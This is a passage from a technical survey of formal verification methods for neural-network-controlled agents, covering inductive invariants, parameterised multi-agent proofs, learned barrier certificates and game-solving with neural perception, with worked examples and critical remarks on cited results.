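Proving a property this way requires finding a suitable set. Hosseini and colleagues use two searches:

- Minimal invariants. The search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, after two steps and so on. It succeeds when a further step adds nothing new. For the two cars, the first step extends the range from 4–6 to every gap above 3 and up to 6, and the second adds nothing.
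- Maximal invariants. The search starts with every state in the model and computes where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on. This set can only shrink. If it comes to contain only safe states, the system is safe from that step on, and the tool has to check only the earlier steps separately.

The maximal search suits systems that recover quickly from any state, but it fails for the two cars. If the model allows gaps from 0 to 10, the range shrinks to 0 to 6 after four steps and then stops shrinking. A follower at a gap of 0 stays there as long as it brakes and the leader keeps slowing down. No real run starts at a gap of 0, but the search does not use the starting states.

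The problem is undecidable in general, so neither search is certain to end. Hosseini and colleagues therefore stop after a fixed number of steps and return "unknown".

### Refuting "eventually"

A finite run can show that something bad has happened, but it usually can't rule out that something good will happen later. For example, if the gap between the two cars is still 4.5 after a thousand steps, it might yet reach 5.

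The exception is a run that returns to a state it has already visited, because the same choices can then repeat forever. Such a run is called a lasso. The path on which the leader keeps slowing down and the gap stays at 4.5 is a lasso that closes after one step, so one step is enough to refute F (d ≥ 5). For agents with memory, the hidden states must also return to their earlier values.

A correct search must require one path to visit the same state twice, but the algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print for this search tests a weaker condition. It computes the set of states that the system can be in at each step without having met the requirement, and returns "false" if two of these sets overlap. Suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at every step, and the requirement is that it eventually reaches at least 10. After one step the number is between 1 and 2, so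 the first two sets both contain 1 and the algorithm wrongly returns "false", even though no path repeats a value and every path meets the requirement. A MILP can express the correct condition because it has separate variables for each step of a path.

Lasso search also misses many real failures, because a system can fail to reach its goal without ever returning to exactly the same state. For example, a pendulum may swing more and more gently around its lowest point and never reach the top.

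The methods complement one another, as an overview by Hosseini and colleagues shows. Each may also return "unknown".

| Method | Always (G) | Eventually (F) | Until (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fixed number of steps | can refute | can prove | can prove or refute |
| Lasso search | neither | can refute | can refute |
| Inductive invariants | can prove | can refute | can refute |

An invariant can refute "eventually φ" by proving "always not φ". Of the two methods, only enclosing the reachable states can prove that φ eventually happens, and only if φ happens on every path within the number of steps checked.

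Hosseini and colleagues tried these methods on two single-agent systems. In Cart Pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The pole's angle must never exceed a given limit, and the cart must never move more than 1 unit from the centre. They trained three recurrent networks and tested each with angle limits between 4.5 and 18 degrees.

The network with 16 nodes failed every time, and the tool showed this in two to three seconds. For the network with two layers of 16, the tool found invariants for all four limits in 5 to 12 seconds. For a single layer of 32, it found an invariant for the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two of the looser ones. The proof for the strictest limit also covers those two, because a pole that never exceeds 4.5 degrees never exceeds 18 degrees.

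Three of these results rely on maximal invariants that the tool found at a search depth of one, which is hard to reconcile with the described set-up. The cart's position may range from −4.8 to 4.8, and a stationary cart at 4.8 cannot come within 1 unit of the centre in one step. The search presumably started from a smaller set of states than the description implies.

In Pendulum, a controller applies torque to swing a pendulum upright, and the pendulum must eventually get close to the top. The tool searched up to 20 steps, and bounds alone did not settle any case. With a single layer of 20 nodes, the runs took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. With two layers of ten nodes, the tool took 8,626 seconds for the easiest target and exceeded the 10,000-second limit for the other three.

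All of these environments involve non-linear physics, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results are about the approximations. The results include no invariant for a system with more than one agent.

### Checking an invariant piece by piece

Even with a suitable set, proving that no step leaves it can be difficult because the proof has to cover the network and the environment together. General-purpose logic solvers scale poorly to large networks. Specialised network verifiers handle larger networks but usually can't represent the environment's behaviour, especially if it is non-deterministic.

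In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) divide the proof between a network verifier and a logic solver, giving each the part it is good at. They introduce an intermediate statement, the bridge, which relates the network's inputs to its outputs. The network verifier proves that the bridge holds whenever the state is in the proposed set. The logic solver then proves that if the bridge holds, the environment's next state is also in the set.

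The bridge has to include the state as well as the network's output. For gaps between 3 and 6, the car's network returns a percept between 0 and 3. That range alone doesn't limit the next gap, which also depends on the current gap.

Their algorithm builds the bridge automatically:

1. Start with the whole proposed set as a single piece.
2. Use the network verifier to bound the network's output on that piece.
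3. Use the logic solver to check whether every possible next state is in the proposed set. If so, the piece is finished.
4. If instead every possible next state is outside the set, report that the set is not an invariant.
5. Otherwise, cut the piece in half along each variable and repeat the process with the smaller pieces.

Suppose we want to prove that the gap between the cars never falls below 2.9, and we propose the gaps from 2.9 to 6.1 as an invariant. Four cuts are enough, dividing this range into five pieces.

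| Current gap | Percept | Follower's action | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9–4.5 | 0–1.5 | brakes | 2.9–5.5 |
| 4.5–4.9 | 1.5–1.9 | brakes | 4.5–5.9 |
| 4.9–5.1 | 1.9–2.1 | either | 2.9–6.1 |
| 5.1–5.3 | 2.1–2.3 | speeds up | 3.1–4.3 |
| 5.3–6.1 | 2.3–3.1 | speeds up | 3.3–5.1 |

Every next gap is between 2.9 and 6.1, so the proof succeeds. For the middle piece, the bounds don't determine which action the follower takes, but both actions lead back into the set.

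With the exact invariant, from 3 to 6, the same procedure would keep cutting the piece around a gap of 5 forever. However small that piece becomes, its bounds allow the follower to brake at a gap slightly above 5, which could take the gap past 6. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that their algorithm may not terminate, though it did in all their experiments. A designer can reduce this risk by leaving slack in both the requirement and the proposed set.

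Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves through a two-dimensional region under a network's control. At each step, the network returns two numbers, and the environment adds a tenth of each to the object's corresponding coordinate. In a non-deterministic version, the environment also multiplies the movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. The networks have two layers, each with between 32 and 1,024 nodes, and Zhou and Tripakis proposed the same rectangle as an invariant for all of them.

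Given the whole problem, the logic solver Z3 needed 40 to 52 seconds for the smallest networks and more than an hour for every network with 64 or more nodes per layer. The piecewise method took at most 5.2 seconds in all 18 cases. It proved that the rectangle was an invariant in 17 of them and disproved it in the other. Even in that case, the object might never leave the safe region, because a different set could be an invariant for that network.

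Reachability tools could also analyse some of these systems quickly, but only over a limited number of steps. NNV, for example, took a few seconds to cover 50 steps of the deterministic version with the largest network. In other cases, NNV and JuliaReach failed because their enclosures were too loose. A successful invariant proof covers all time, but here it shows only that the object stays in the safe region, not that it reaches its goal.

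Both of the method's main limitations become more serious with several agents. Someone has to propose the invariant, and a good rectangle is much harder to guess for several moving objects that react to one another than for one. Some methods for large groups learn such sets from data instead. The cutting also takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Halving a piece along every variable makes 4 new pieces with two variables, 16 with the four in VCAS[2] (relative altitude, two climb rates and time), and 4,096 with twelve. Zhou and Tripakis tested only systems with two variables and a single neural controller.

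## Proofs that hold for any number of agents

The methods described so far work only when the number of agents is fixed in advance, so a proof about four agents covers only systems of four. Suppose delivery robots wait in a corridor with ten bays, and each robot takes any free bay. Ten or fewer robots never block the corridor, but an eleventh does. Even proofs for every size up to ten would therefore not cover fifty robots. Checking fifty directly is infeasible, because with two options per agent there are about 10¹⁵ joint actions in a single step.

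Designers often don't know how many agents a system will have. Every robot in a swarm runs the same program, and an operator may send out 20 robots one day and 200 the next. In an open system, such as traffic at a junction, agents join and leave while it runs. Parameterised verification therefore treats the number of agents, n, as unknown and tries to prove a property for every n.

Kouvaros notes that this problem is undecidable in general, even when the agents are purely symbolic. Each agent can serve as one cell of a computer's memory, so a question about systems of every size can encode whether a program halts. Researchers have therefore looked for restricted classes of systems that have a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more does not change whether the property holds. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) proves that, for one class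 of systems and formulas, checking as many agents as the formula mentions is enough. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) deals with safety properties, such as two agents never being in a restricted area together. Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a tool, MCMAS-P, that verified foraging and aggregation algorithms for robot swarms of any size. None of these methods covered agents with neural networks.

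### One template, copied n times

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended neural interpreted systems to an unknown number of agents. The modeller describes one agent template, in which a neural network produces the percept and a protocol lists the permitted actions. The system S(n) consists of an environment and n copies of the template, which all start in the same state.

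An agent's next private state may depend on its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the agents performed, but not on which agents, or how many, performed each action. For example, the set is {guard, rest} whether one agent guards and two rest or one guards and 99 rest.

A property in this framework is about any m agents, for example "any two agents are alive after k steps". It has a fixed horizon, and its path quantifiers must be either all universal ("on every path") or all existential ("on some path"). Since the agents are identical copies, checking agents 1 to m is enough. In a system of 50 agents, one check of a two-agent property replaces separate checks of 1,225 pairs.

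Kouvaros and colleagues solve two problems:

- Parameterised verification: does the property hold in S(n) for every n ≥ m?
- Emergence identification: is there a number th such that the property holds in S(n) for every n ≥ th? Such a number is called an emergence threshold.

The second problem matters because some group behaviours are possible only with enough agents.

### A colony that needs guards

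The test case is a guarding game. Each agent in a colony has a health between 0 and 4, starts at 3 and dies at 0. At every step, each agent that guards loses 2. If at least one agent guards, those that rest gain 1, up to 4. If no agent guards, every agent loses 3.

A network with two hidden layers of four ReLU nodes receives the agent's health and estimates the value of guarding and of resting. The resulting percept indicates whether the agent volunteers to guard. A volunteer may guard or rest, and an agent that doesn't volunteer must rest. Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in games with four agents, all of which used the same network. The rewards reflected the conflict between an agent's interest in resting and the colony's need for a guard.

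### The zero-one abstraction

To cover every size at once, Kouvaros and colleagues keep m ordinary agents and replace all the others with a single "zero-one agent". For each local state, it records whether no agent or at least one agent is in that state, but not how many. One step works as follows:

1. The zero-one agent's state is a set of local states, those that at least one of the other agents occupies.
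2. For each local state in the set, it chooses one or more of the permitted actions. Choosing both "guard" and "rest" means that some agents in that state guard and others rest.
3. It applies the template's transition function to every chosen pair of state and action, and collects the resulting private states.
4. It runs the network on each result and collects the percepts.

In the guarding game, the other agents all start with a health of 3, so the first set is {3}. If some guard and some rest, the next set is {1, 4}. If the agents at 4 split again while those at 1 rest, the set becomes {2, 4}. The first step requires at least two other agents and both steps together require at least three, but the same sets could also describe a million.

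The abstract system consists of the zero-one agent, the m ordinary agents and the environment. It has a known number of agents, so VENMAS can check it. But the zero-one agent has many more options than an ordinary agent. With two permitted actions, it has three choices for each occupied state (all guard, all rest, or some of each), so four occupied states give 81 combinations.

One system simulates another up to b steps if it can match everything the other does for b steps, with the same basic statements true of agents 1 to m. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three such results:

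- The abstract system simulates every concrete system with at least m + 1 agents. The zero-one agent can do whatever the remaining agents do between them.
- For any fixed horizon, some concrete system simulates the abstract one. It needs enough agents to split up whenever the zero-one agent chooses several actions. With at most two actions per state, 2ᵇ additional agents are always enough for b steps, because each group can halve at every step.
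- Every concrete system simulates all smaller ones. The additional agents can copy an existing agent, which leaves the set of actions unchanged.

If one system simulates another, a universal property of the first also holds in the second, because the first has every behaviour of the second. Existential properties carry over from the second to the first. This leads to two procedures.

A universal property holds for systems of every size exactly when both the abstract system and S(m) satisfy it. If the abstract system satisfies the property, m + 1 is an emergence threshold; otherwise, no emergence threshold exists.

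To check an existential property, one first finds the smallest n for which S(n) simulates the abstract system up to the horizon, then checks every system from S(m) to S(n). The property holds for every size exactly when all of these systems satisfy it. If S(n) satisfies it, n is an emergence threshold; otherwise, no emergence threshold exists.

The third result makes some of these checks unnecessary. In this model, a larger group can imitate a smaller one, so adding agents never removes a possible behaviour. A universal property that holds for m + 1 agents therefore also holds for m, and an existential property that holds for m agents holds for every larger number. Adding agents can make a good outcome possible, but cannot guarantee it if the smaller group could not.

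### What the checks found

The existential property was that two given agents can both be alive after k steps. The table shows how many seconds VENMAS took for different colony sizes on an ordinary desktop computer. A dash means it timed out after an hour.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 (false) | 5.49 (false) | 61.47 (false) |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
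| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | – | – |

For horizons of three, four and five steps, the property is false with two agents and true with three, so the emergence threshold is 3. These two results also determine the answer for every larger number of agents, including six, for which the direct check timed out at four steps.

The threshold follows from how much health the agents gain and lose. With two agents, the guard loses 2 and the other gains at most 1, so the colony loses health at every step. At best, they go from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then to (2, 2), after which at least one must die. With three agents, the two that rest can gain back what the guard loses. By taking turns as guard, they can go from (3, 3, 3) to (4, 4, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 3).

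The universal property was that two or three given agents are alive after k steps on every path. It fails after one step, because all the agents may rest, which drops their health from 3 to 0. No number of agents guarantees survival, so there is no emergence threshold. VENMAS refuted the two-agent version in 0.66 seconds for one step and 20.59 seconds for five. It timed out at three and six steps, where the property must also be false because dead agents don't recover. The three-agent version took about 37 minutes at five steps.

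Requiring every volunteer to guard wouldn't fix the problem either. All the agents would guard in the first step and fall to a health of 1. In the second step they would all receive the same percept, so they would either all guard and lose 2 or all rest and lose 3. Identical agents that start in the same state and follow deterministic rules can't take turns. The model doesn't allow different starting states or random choices, either of which might solve this.

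### How far the result reaches

The experiment barely tests the neural side of the method. Health takes only five values, so one could replace the network with a five-row table and use an older method for symbolic agents. A network that reads continuous measurements would be a harder test, especially for the abstract system, which already timed out with eight hidden nodes per network.

The theorem also excludes many real groups, because the agents must be identical and act at the same moment, and the horizon must be fixed. Without a fixed horizon, the number of agents needed to match the zero-one agent could grow without limit. The method doesn't cover strategic properties, such as whether three agents can keep the colony alive whatever the others do. Kouvaros and colleagues leave strategic properties and agents that don't all act at once to future work. According to Kouvaros's overview,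 methods for purely symbolic agents had already handled both, as well as groups with several types of agent.

Because the agents can't count, the model can't represent a lift that fails when more than ten robots enter. The model also doesn't directly fit the two aircraft of VCAS[2], where each advisory system reads the other aircraft's climb rate, because its agents perceive each other only through an environment that registers which actions occurred.

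### Learned certificates for large groups

Researchers in robot control have approached the same problem by learning a safety certificate that depends only on an agent's neighbours. The usual certificate is a control barrier function, which plays a role in continuous time similar to that of an inductive invariant. It assigns a number h to every state, and the certified states are those with h ≥ 0. The controller must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may decrease while it is positive, but not once it reaches 0.

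*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) defines a graph control barrier function, which takes as input the states of one agent and its nearest neighbours within a sensing radius. Every agent uses the same function. A neighbour's influence must fall to zero at the edge of the radius, so that the function's value doesn't jump when an agent enters or leaves. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also divides the safety of a group into the safety of each agent's neighbourhood.

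Zhang and colleagues prove that such a function keeps a group of any size free of collisions for all time, provided that h ≥ 0 for every agent at the start. This result is stronger than the one for the guarding game in that it has no fixed horizon and handles distances between particular agents. But the theorem assumes that the function meets the barrier condition in every state. The network they train is only a candidate, because training penalises violations at sampled states and the condition may still fail elsewhere.

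The evidence for the trained network is therefore experimental. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 8 agents and tested it with up to 1,024. With more than 1,000 agents, over 80 percent avoided every collision. If all the theorem's assumptions had held, no agents would have collided. Either the function was invalid in some states, some runs started outside the certified set, or the simulation's discrete time steps broke the continuous-time argument.

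Six real drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision. This result is encouraging, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level it is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent.

Zhang and colleagues write that formally verifying the learned networks is "difficult, if not impossible". The condition is local, so a verifier wouldn't have to consider a thousand agents at once. It would still have to consider an agent's neighbours and their neighbours, because the change in h depends on the neighbours' actions, which depend on which agents they perceive.

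Two later papers make parts of this more feasible. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces computationally intensive logic solvers with bound propagation to verify larger barrier networks. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, verify certificates for several interacting agents. For each agent, they train a controller, a barrier function and a function that measures progress towards the goal. A network verifier then searches for states that violate the certificates' conditions. If it finds any, they add similar states to the training data and train again, until the verifier finds none.

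They apply this to four robots and to a platoon of one leading vehicle and three followers. The verifier analyses a learned approximation of the agents' motion, so the conditions include a safety margin for the approximation's error. Part of that margin is the largest error measured on a grid of states, so the guarantee holds only if the error is no larger between grid points.

Zhou and colleagues also present a theorem for reusing certificates, but as stated it doesn't prove their claim that certificates can transfer from small systems to larger ones. It requires mapping each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one, so the new system can't have more agents. A similar theorem for larger groups may be provable for collision avoidance, where the conditions are local. Proving that agents reach the goal is harder, because the proof also needs a stability condition on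 a matrix with one row for every agent, and that condition could fail as the group grows.

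## Solving games between agents with neural perception

The proofs described so far establish whether something can happen, such as the guarding colony dying out if all its members rest at once, but not how likely it is or what each member should do. To work these out, researchers add probabilities and rewards to the model and solve it as a game. Most of this work on agents with neural perception comes from one group, centred on the University of Oxford.

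### Rewards and values

The group's model is the neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game, the probabilistic counterpart of the neural interpreted system. It has finitely many local states and percepts but a continuous environment. The agents act at the same time ("concurrent"), and their local states change partly by chance ("stochastic").

Each step also brings a reward, which depends on the state and the agents' actions. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, one agent tries to maximise the expected total reward and the other to minimise it. Runs are infinite, so the total is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. More than two agents can play if they form two opposing coalitions.

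The value of a state is the highest expected total that the first agent can guarantee there, whatever the second agent does. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. An opponent who can predict the first player's choice will always win. The first player can guarantee an average of 0, the value of the game, by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Every one-round game of this kind with finitely many actions (a matrix game) has a value, and a linear program finds it together with an optimal strategy.

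### Splitting the space into regions

When the environment's state consists of real numbers, there are infinitely many states, so it is impossible to solve a separate matrix game for each. But a perception network returns only finitely many percepts. The pre-image of a percept is the set of inputs for which the network returns it, and for a ReLU classifier each pre-image consists of finitely many regions with flat boundaries. If the rewards are constant on each of finitely many regions, the values computed in each round are too.

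Suppose that both drivers in the car-following example can choose freely. The follower can brake, which widens the gap by 1, or speed up, which narrows it by 1. The leader can hold its speed, which leaves the gap unchanged, or slow down, which narrows it by 1. A network classifies the gap as "short" if it is below 3, "right" if it is at least 3 but below 5, and "long" if it is 5 or more. The follower earns 1 for each step when the gap is "right", the leader tries to prevent this, and β is 0.6.

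The algorithm, value iteration, starts with a value of 0 everywhere. After the first round, the value of each gap is its immediate reward, 1 if the gap is right and 0 otherwise. The second round works as follows:

1. For each pair of actions, find the gaps from which the next gap is right. If the follower brakes and the leader holds its speed, the gap grows by 1, so these are the gaps from 2 to 4. The other three pairs give 3 to 5, 4 to 6 and 5 to 7. The boundaries of these ranges split the gaps at every whole number from 2 to 7.
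2. Solve one matrix game in each region. All the gaps in a region lead to the same next values, so it is enough to pick one of them.
3. Multiply the value of the matrix game by 0.6 and add the immediate reward.

In the table, each pair of numbers gives the next value if the leader holds its speed and if it slows down.

| Current gap | Follower brakes | Follower speeds up | Value of the matrix game | New value |
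|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4–5 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5–6 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6–7 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between 4 and 5, the drivers play a version of matching pennies. If the leader expects the follower to brake, the leader holds its speed and the gap becomes too long. If it expects the follower to speed up, it slows down and the gap becomes too short. The follower should therefore brake or speed up with equal probability. In the third round, the follower should brake in this range about 70 percent of the time, because a gap that is slightly too long is easier to correct than one that is too short.

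### Convergence and the parking game

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* proves that this procedure converges to the true values under three main conditions. The percepts and rewards must be constant on each of finitely many regions. The environment must move so that, for any division of the next states into finitely many regions, the current states can also be divided into finitely many regions that each lead into only one of them. β must be less than 1, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. If the motion is also linear and invertible on each region, all the regions are polyhedra, which a computer can store as lists of linear inequalities.

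The number of regions is finite in every round but may keep growing. It stays small in the example because every move changes the gap by a whole number, so the boundaries always fall on whole numbers.

The paper's own example benefits from the same kind of regularity. Two cars move on a square of side 4 with two parking spots, and each move covers 0.5. The red car's goal is to reach the spot it has chosen, and the blue car's goal is to crash into the red car. The perception function assigns each car to one of 16 cells of side 1. The red car earns 1,000 if it appears to be in the cell of its chosen spot and the blue car does not, and 500 if both appear to be there. If both cars appear to be in the same cell anywhere else, the red car loses 1,000. β is again 0.6.

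A prototype solved this game in 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds (about 64 minutes). The final division had an 8-by-8 grid for each car, giving 4,096 regions for each of the red car's two choices of spot. Each grid cell has a side of 0.5, the length of one move. With moves of 0.3, the boundaries could fall on every multiple of 0.1, which would give 40-by-40 grids and up to 2.56 million regions for each choice.

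The experiment used a linear classifier instead of a neural network, and the classifier's boundaries form a regular grid. The paper also describes a ReLU classifier with ten hidden nodes for the same task. Its boundaries are irregular, so shifting them by half a unit at a time would probably produce many more regions.

The prototype stops when two successive rounds differ by less than 10⁻⁶. The paper warns that such a rule does not guarantee an error below 10⁻⁶, but in this case running 46 rounds does, apart from rounding. The true values can't exceed 1,000/(1 − 0.6) = 2,500 in size, and 46 rounds multiply the initial error by at most 0.6⁴⁶, which leaves an error of less than 2 × 10⁻⁷.

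Some of the red car's optimal moves look odd. In one region, it can't avoid a crash, so it moves away from its parking spot to delay the crash by one step, which reduces the discounted penalty from 1,000 to 600. In another region, it drives to where the rules allow it to switch to the other parking spot at random.

The rewards in this game depend on the percepts, not the cars' true positions. Two cars in opposite corners of a cell count as having crashed, although they are about 1.4 units apart, while two cars that almost touch across a cell boundary do not. If the perception function misplaced a car, the reward would contain the same mistake, so the computed value couldn't reveal it. The method also allows rewards based on true positions, which would be better for a safety analysis.

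### Agents whose aims are different but not opposed

Drivers and pilots rarely want to harm one another. When each agent has its own rewards, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents receive signals from a shared source, such as a traffic light, and no agent can gain by disobeying its signal.

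Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3. A car that gets through safely earns 5, and a car that yields loses 5, or 10 if all three yield. A car in an accident loses 100 or 1,000, depending on who had right of way. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, car 2 yields and the others proceed, so cars 1 and 3 earn 5 each and car 2 loses 5. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, where the payoffs are as equal as possible, the cars nearly always yield, so each loses more than 9 on average. If a shared signal lets car 2 go half the time and cars 1 and 3 go the other half, every car averages 0.

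In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) compute both kinds of equilibrium for agents with neural perception, over a fixed horizon and with undiscounted rewards. They require subgame perfection, which means the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point that play could reach, even those the agents would reach only by mistake. Among these equilibria, they look for the one with the highest total reward over all the agents.

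The method starts from a single initial state and builds the tree of everything that could happen from there. It runs the networks only on the states in the tree, so the networks don't have to be piecewise linear, and no solver has to encode their nodes. But the result applies only to that initial state, so an aircraft that starts one foot higher needs a new tree.

### Why working backwards can go wrong

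The standard way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which solves the last stage first and then each earlier stage in turn, given what will happen afterwards. Yan and colleagues prove that when a stage has several equilibria, choosing the one with the highest total payoff can lead to an arbitrarily bad result, even though that choice seems natural.

In one example, two agents play for two stages. If the first agent moves down, the agents reach a second-stage game with three Nash equilibria, whose payoffs are (0, 8), (0, 1.6) and (5, 2). Backward induction chooses the first because its total payoff, 8, is the highest. The first agent would then get 0 by moving down, so it moves up, which gives it 1 and the second agent 1 + φ, where φ can be any negative number. If φ is −100, the total is −98. If backward induction had chosen (5, 2), the first agent would have moved down and the total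 would have been 7.

One can find the best equilibrium by solving a single non-linear program for the whole tree, but the program grows exponentially with the horizon. Yan and colleagues therefore propose a method that repairs an equilibrium a little at a time, which they call frozen subgame improvement:

1. Use backward induction to find any equilibrium.
2. Choose a path from the initial state to a last decision, for example at random.
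3. Keep the agents' strategies fixed everywhere else, and let a solver change their choices along this path to raise the total as far as possible, on condition that the result is still an equilibrium.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In the two-stage example, the solver can change the first move and the second-stage equilibrium together, which backward induction never does. The total never falls, and stopping the solver at any point gives a valid equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

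Another parking game used to test the method has two cars and two parking slots on a grid of 20 cells. Each move subtracts 1 from a car's reward, and the second car earns a bonus of 5.5 for visiting a particular cell early. Over eight steps, backward induction found a Nash equilibrium with a total reward of −5.0, and the repair method found one with −4.5. With correlated equilibria, both methods reached −1.5. Over six steps, the correlated equilibrium from backward induction had a total of −2.5, because the second car collected its bonus and then had no time left to park. The repair method found a better one in which both cars park. The computations took a few seconds, but the game has fewer than 400 states, and the agents perceive their positions exactly, without a neural network.

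### Pilots who may lose trust in the advice

VCAS[2], the scenario with two aircraft, is a better test because its advisories come from the original networks. In this version each pilot can also choose not to accelerate, and the pilot's local state is a level of trust in the advisory system, from 1 to 4. Trust starts at 4. At each step it stays the same with probability ε. Otherwise it falls by one level if the pilot ignores the advisory and rises by one, up to 4, if the pilot complies. The model treats any non-zero acceleration as compliance, so a pilot who is told "clear of conflict" and doesn't accelerate counts as ignoring the advice.

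In the first experiment, the equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than zero-sum strategies did. This is unsurprising, because both pilots were rewarded for the relative altitude at a chosen moment, whereas in the zero-sum game the intruder tried to reduce that altitude. Akintunde and colleagues also treated the intruder as an opponent when they checked whether the ownship could ensure safety. Real pilots neither cooperate perfectly nor try to collide, so neither analysis describes them exactly.

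The second experiment also rewarded trust and penalised fuel use. The aircraft started 50 feet apart in altitude, and Yan and colleagues set a safety limit of 200 feet.

| Seconds | States with ε = 0 for both pilots | States with ε = 0.1 and 0.2 | Altitude difference reached | Advisories ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 251 | 82 feet | none |
| 3 | 836 | 3,174 | 123 feet | none |
| 4 | 6,997 | 36,639 | 199 feet | 20–25 percent |

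Building the largest tree took about 25 minutes, and backward induction then took less than half a minute. Each second added to the horizon multiplied the number of states by about 8 without uncertainty and about 12 with it, so longer horizons soon become infeasible, as they did for VENMAS.

The rewards that Yan and colleagues define may explain why the aircraft stop at 199 feet in every version of their experiment. Below the safety limit of 200 feet, the pilots receive more reward for greater separation and higher trust, and there is no penalty for using fuel. Above the limit, they receive no reward and are penalized for using fuel, so a pilot who crosses it loses reward. Yan and colleagues give a different explanation, suggesting that with four seconds available, the ownship's pilot can do better by ignoring an advisory and saving fuel. The strategies are optimal for the rewards as defined,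 but a designer would presumably want the aircraft to cross the limit.

### When an agent knows only its percept

All of these game-solving methods assume full observability, so their strategies may use information that an agent doesn't perceive. In the car-following game, the follower should always brake at a gap of 3.5 but choose at random at 4.5. Its network returns "right" in both cases, so a follower that relies on its network can't use this strategy. The strategies that VENMAS considers have the same problem.

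If the opponent sees everything, an agent that knows only its percepts cannot guarantee more than the value computed under full observability, and it may be unable to guarantee even that value.

In their 2023 paper on partially observable games, Yan and colleagues drop the assumption of full information for one of the two agents. This agent knows only its own local state, percepts and actions, while its opponent knows everything. This is a reasonable worst case for a safety analysis. Limiting partial information to one agent also keeps the problem manageable. If both agents had partial information, each would have to reason about what the other believes, what the other believes about its own beliefs, and so on. An opponent who knows everything can work out what the first agent believes.

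A belief is a probability distribution over the environment states compatible with the latest percept. Suppose the follower perceives "right" and believes with probability q that the gap is below 4, and suppose only the next step counts. If the follower brakes, the next gap is right when the current gap is below 4, but otherwise the leader can prevent it, so the follower succeeds with probability q. If it chooses at random with equal probabilities, it succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the gap. The value is therefore the larger of q and 0.5. At q = 0.8, the follower should brake and succeeds with probability 0.8. If it knew the gap exactly, it would succeed with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

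As a function of q, this value is the higher of two straight lines. Yan and colleagues prove that value iteration preserves this shape for whole games, so that after each round the value is the maximum of finitely many functions that are linear in the belief. The number of functions grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they use heuristic search value iteration, which maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value. Starting from the initial belief, it explores the later beliefs that contribute most to the difference between the bounds, and tightens the bounds there. They assume that the game has a value and prove that the difference at the initial belief eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. The bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop the search early.

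The perception network's pre-image consists of polyhedra, but this implementation represents a belief as a list of particles, which are individual states with probabilities. Earlier work on a single agent also used polyhedral regions for beliefs. Particles are simpler to compute with, but they are more sensitive to disturbances, and a good approximation may need many of them. The initial beliefs in the experiments had only one or two particles, so the bounds apply to one or two exact starting positions, not to a range.

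### The pursuer and the pedestrian

The first test is a pursuit game on a square of nine cells. The pursuer locates itself with a neural network of 14 hidden nodes and can't see the evader, which sees everything. The pursuer earns 100 for each step on which they share a cell. In the second test, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing. Its network, which Yan and colleagues trained on a public dataset of street scenes, uses two successive positions of the pedestrian to classify them as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The vehicle can change its speed between 0 and 30 kilometres per hour, and the pedestrian can step out or turn back at any time.

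| Game | β | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 min |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 min |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 120 min |
| One pursuer, less accurate network | 0.99 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 3 min |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 120 min |
| Pedestrian, one starting point | 0.7 | 620.5 | 666.7 | 120 min |
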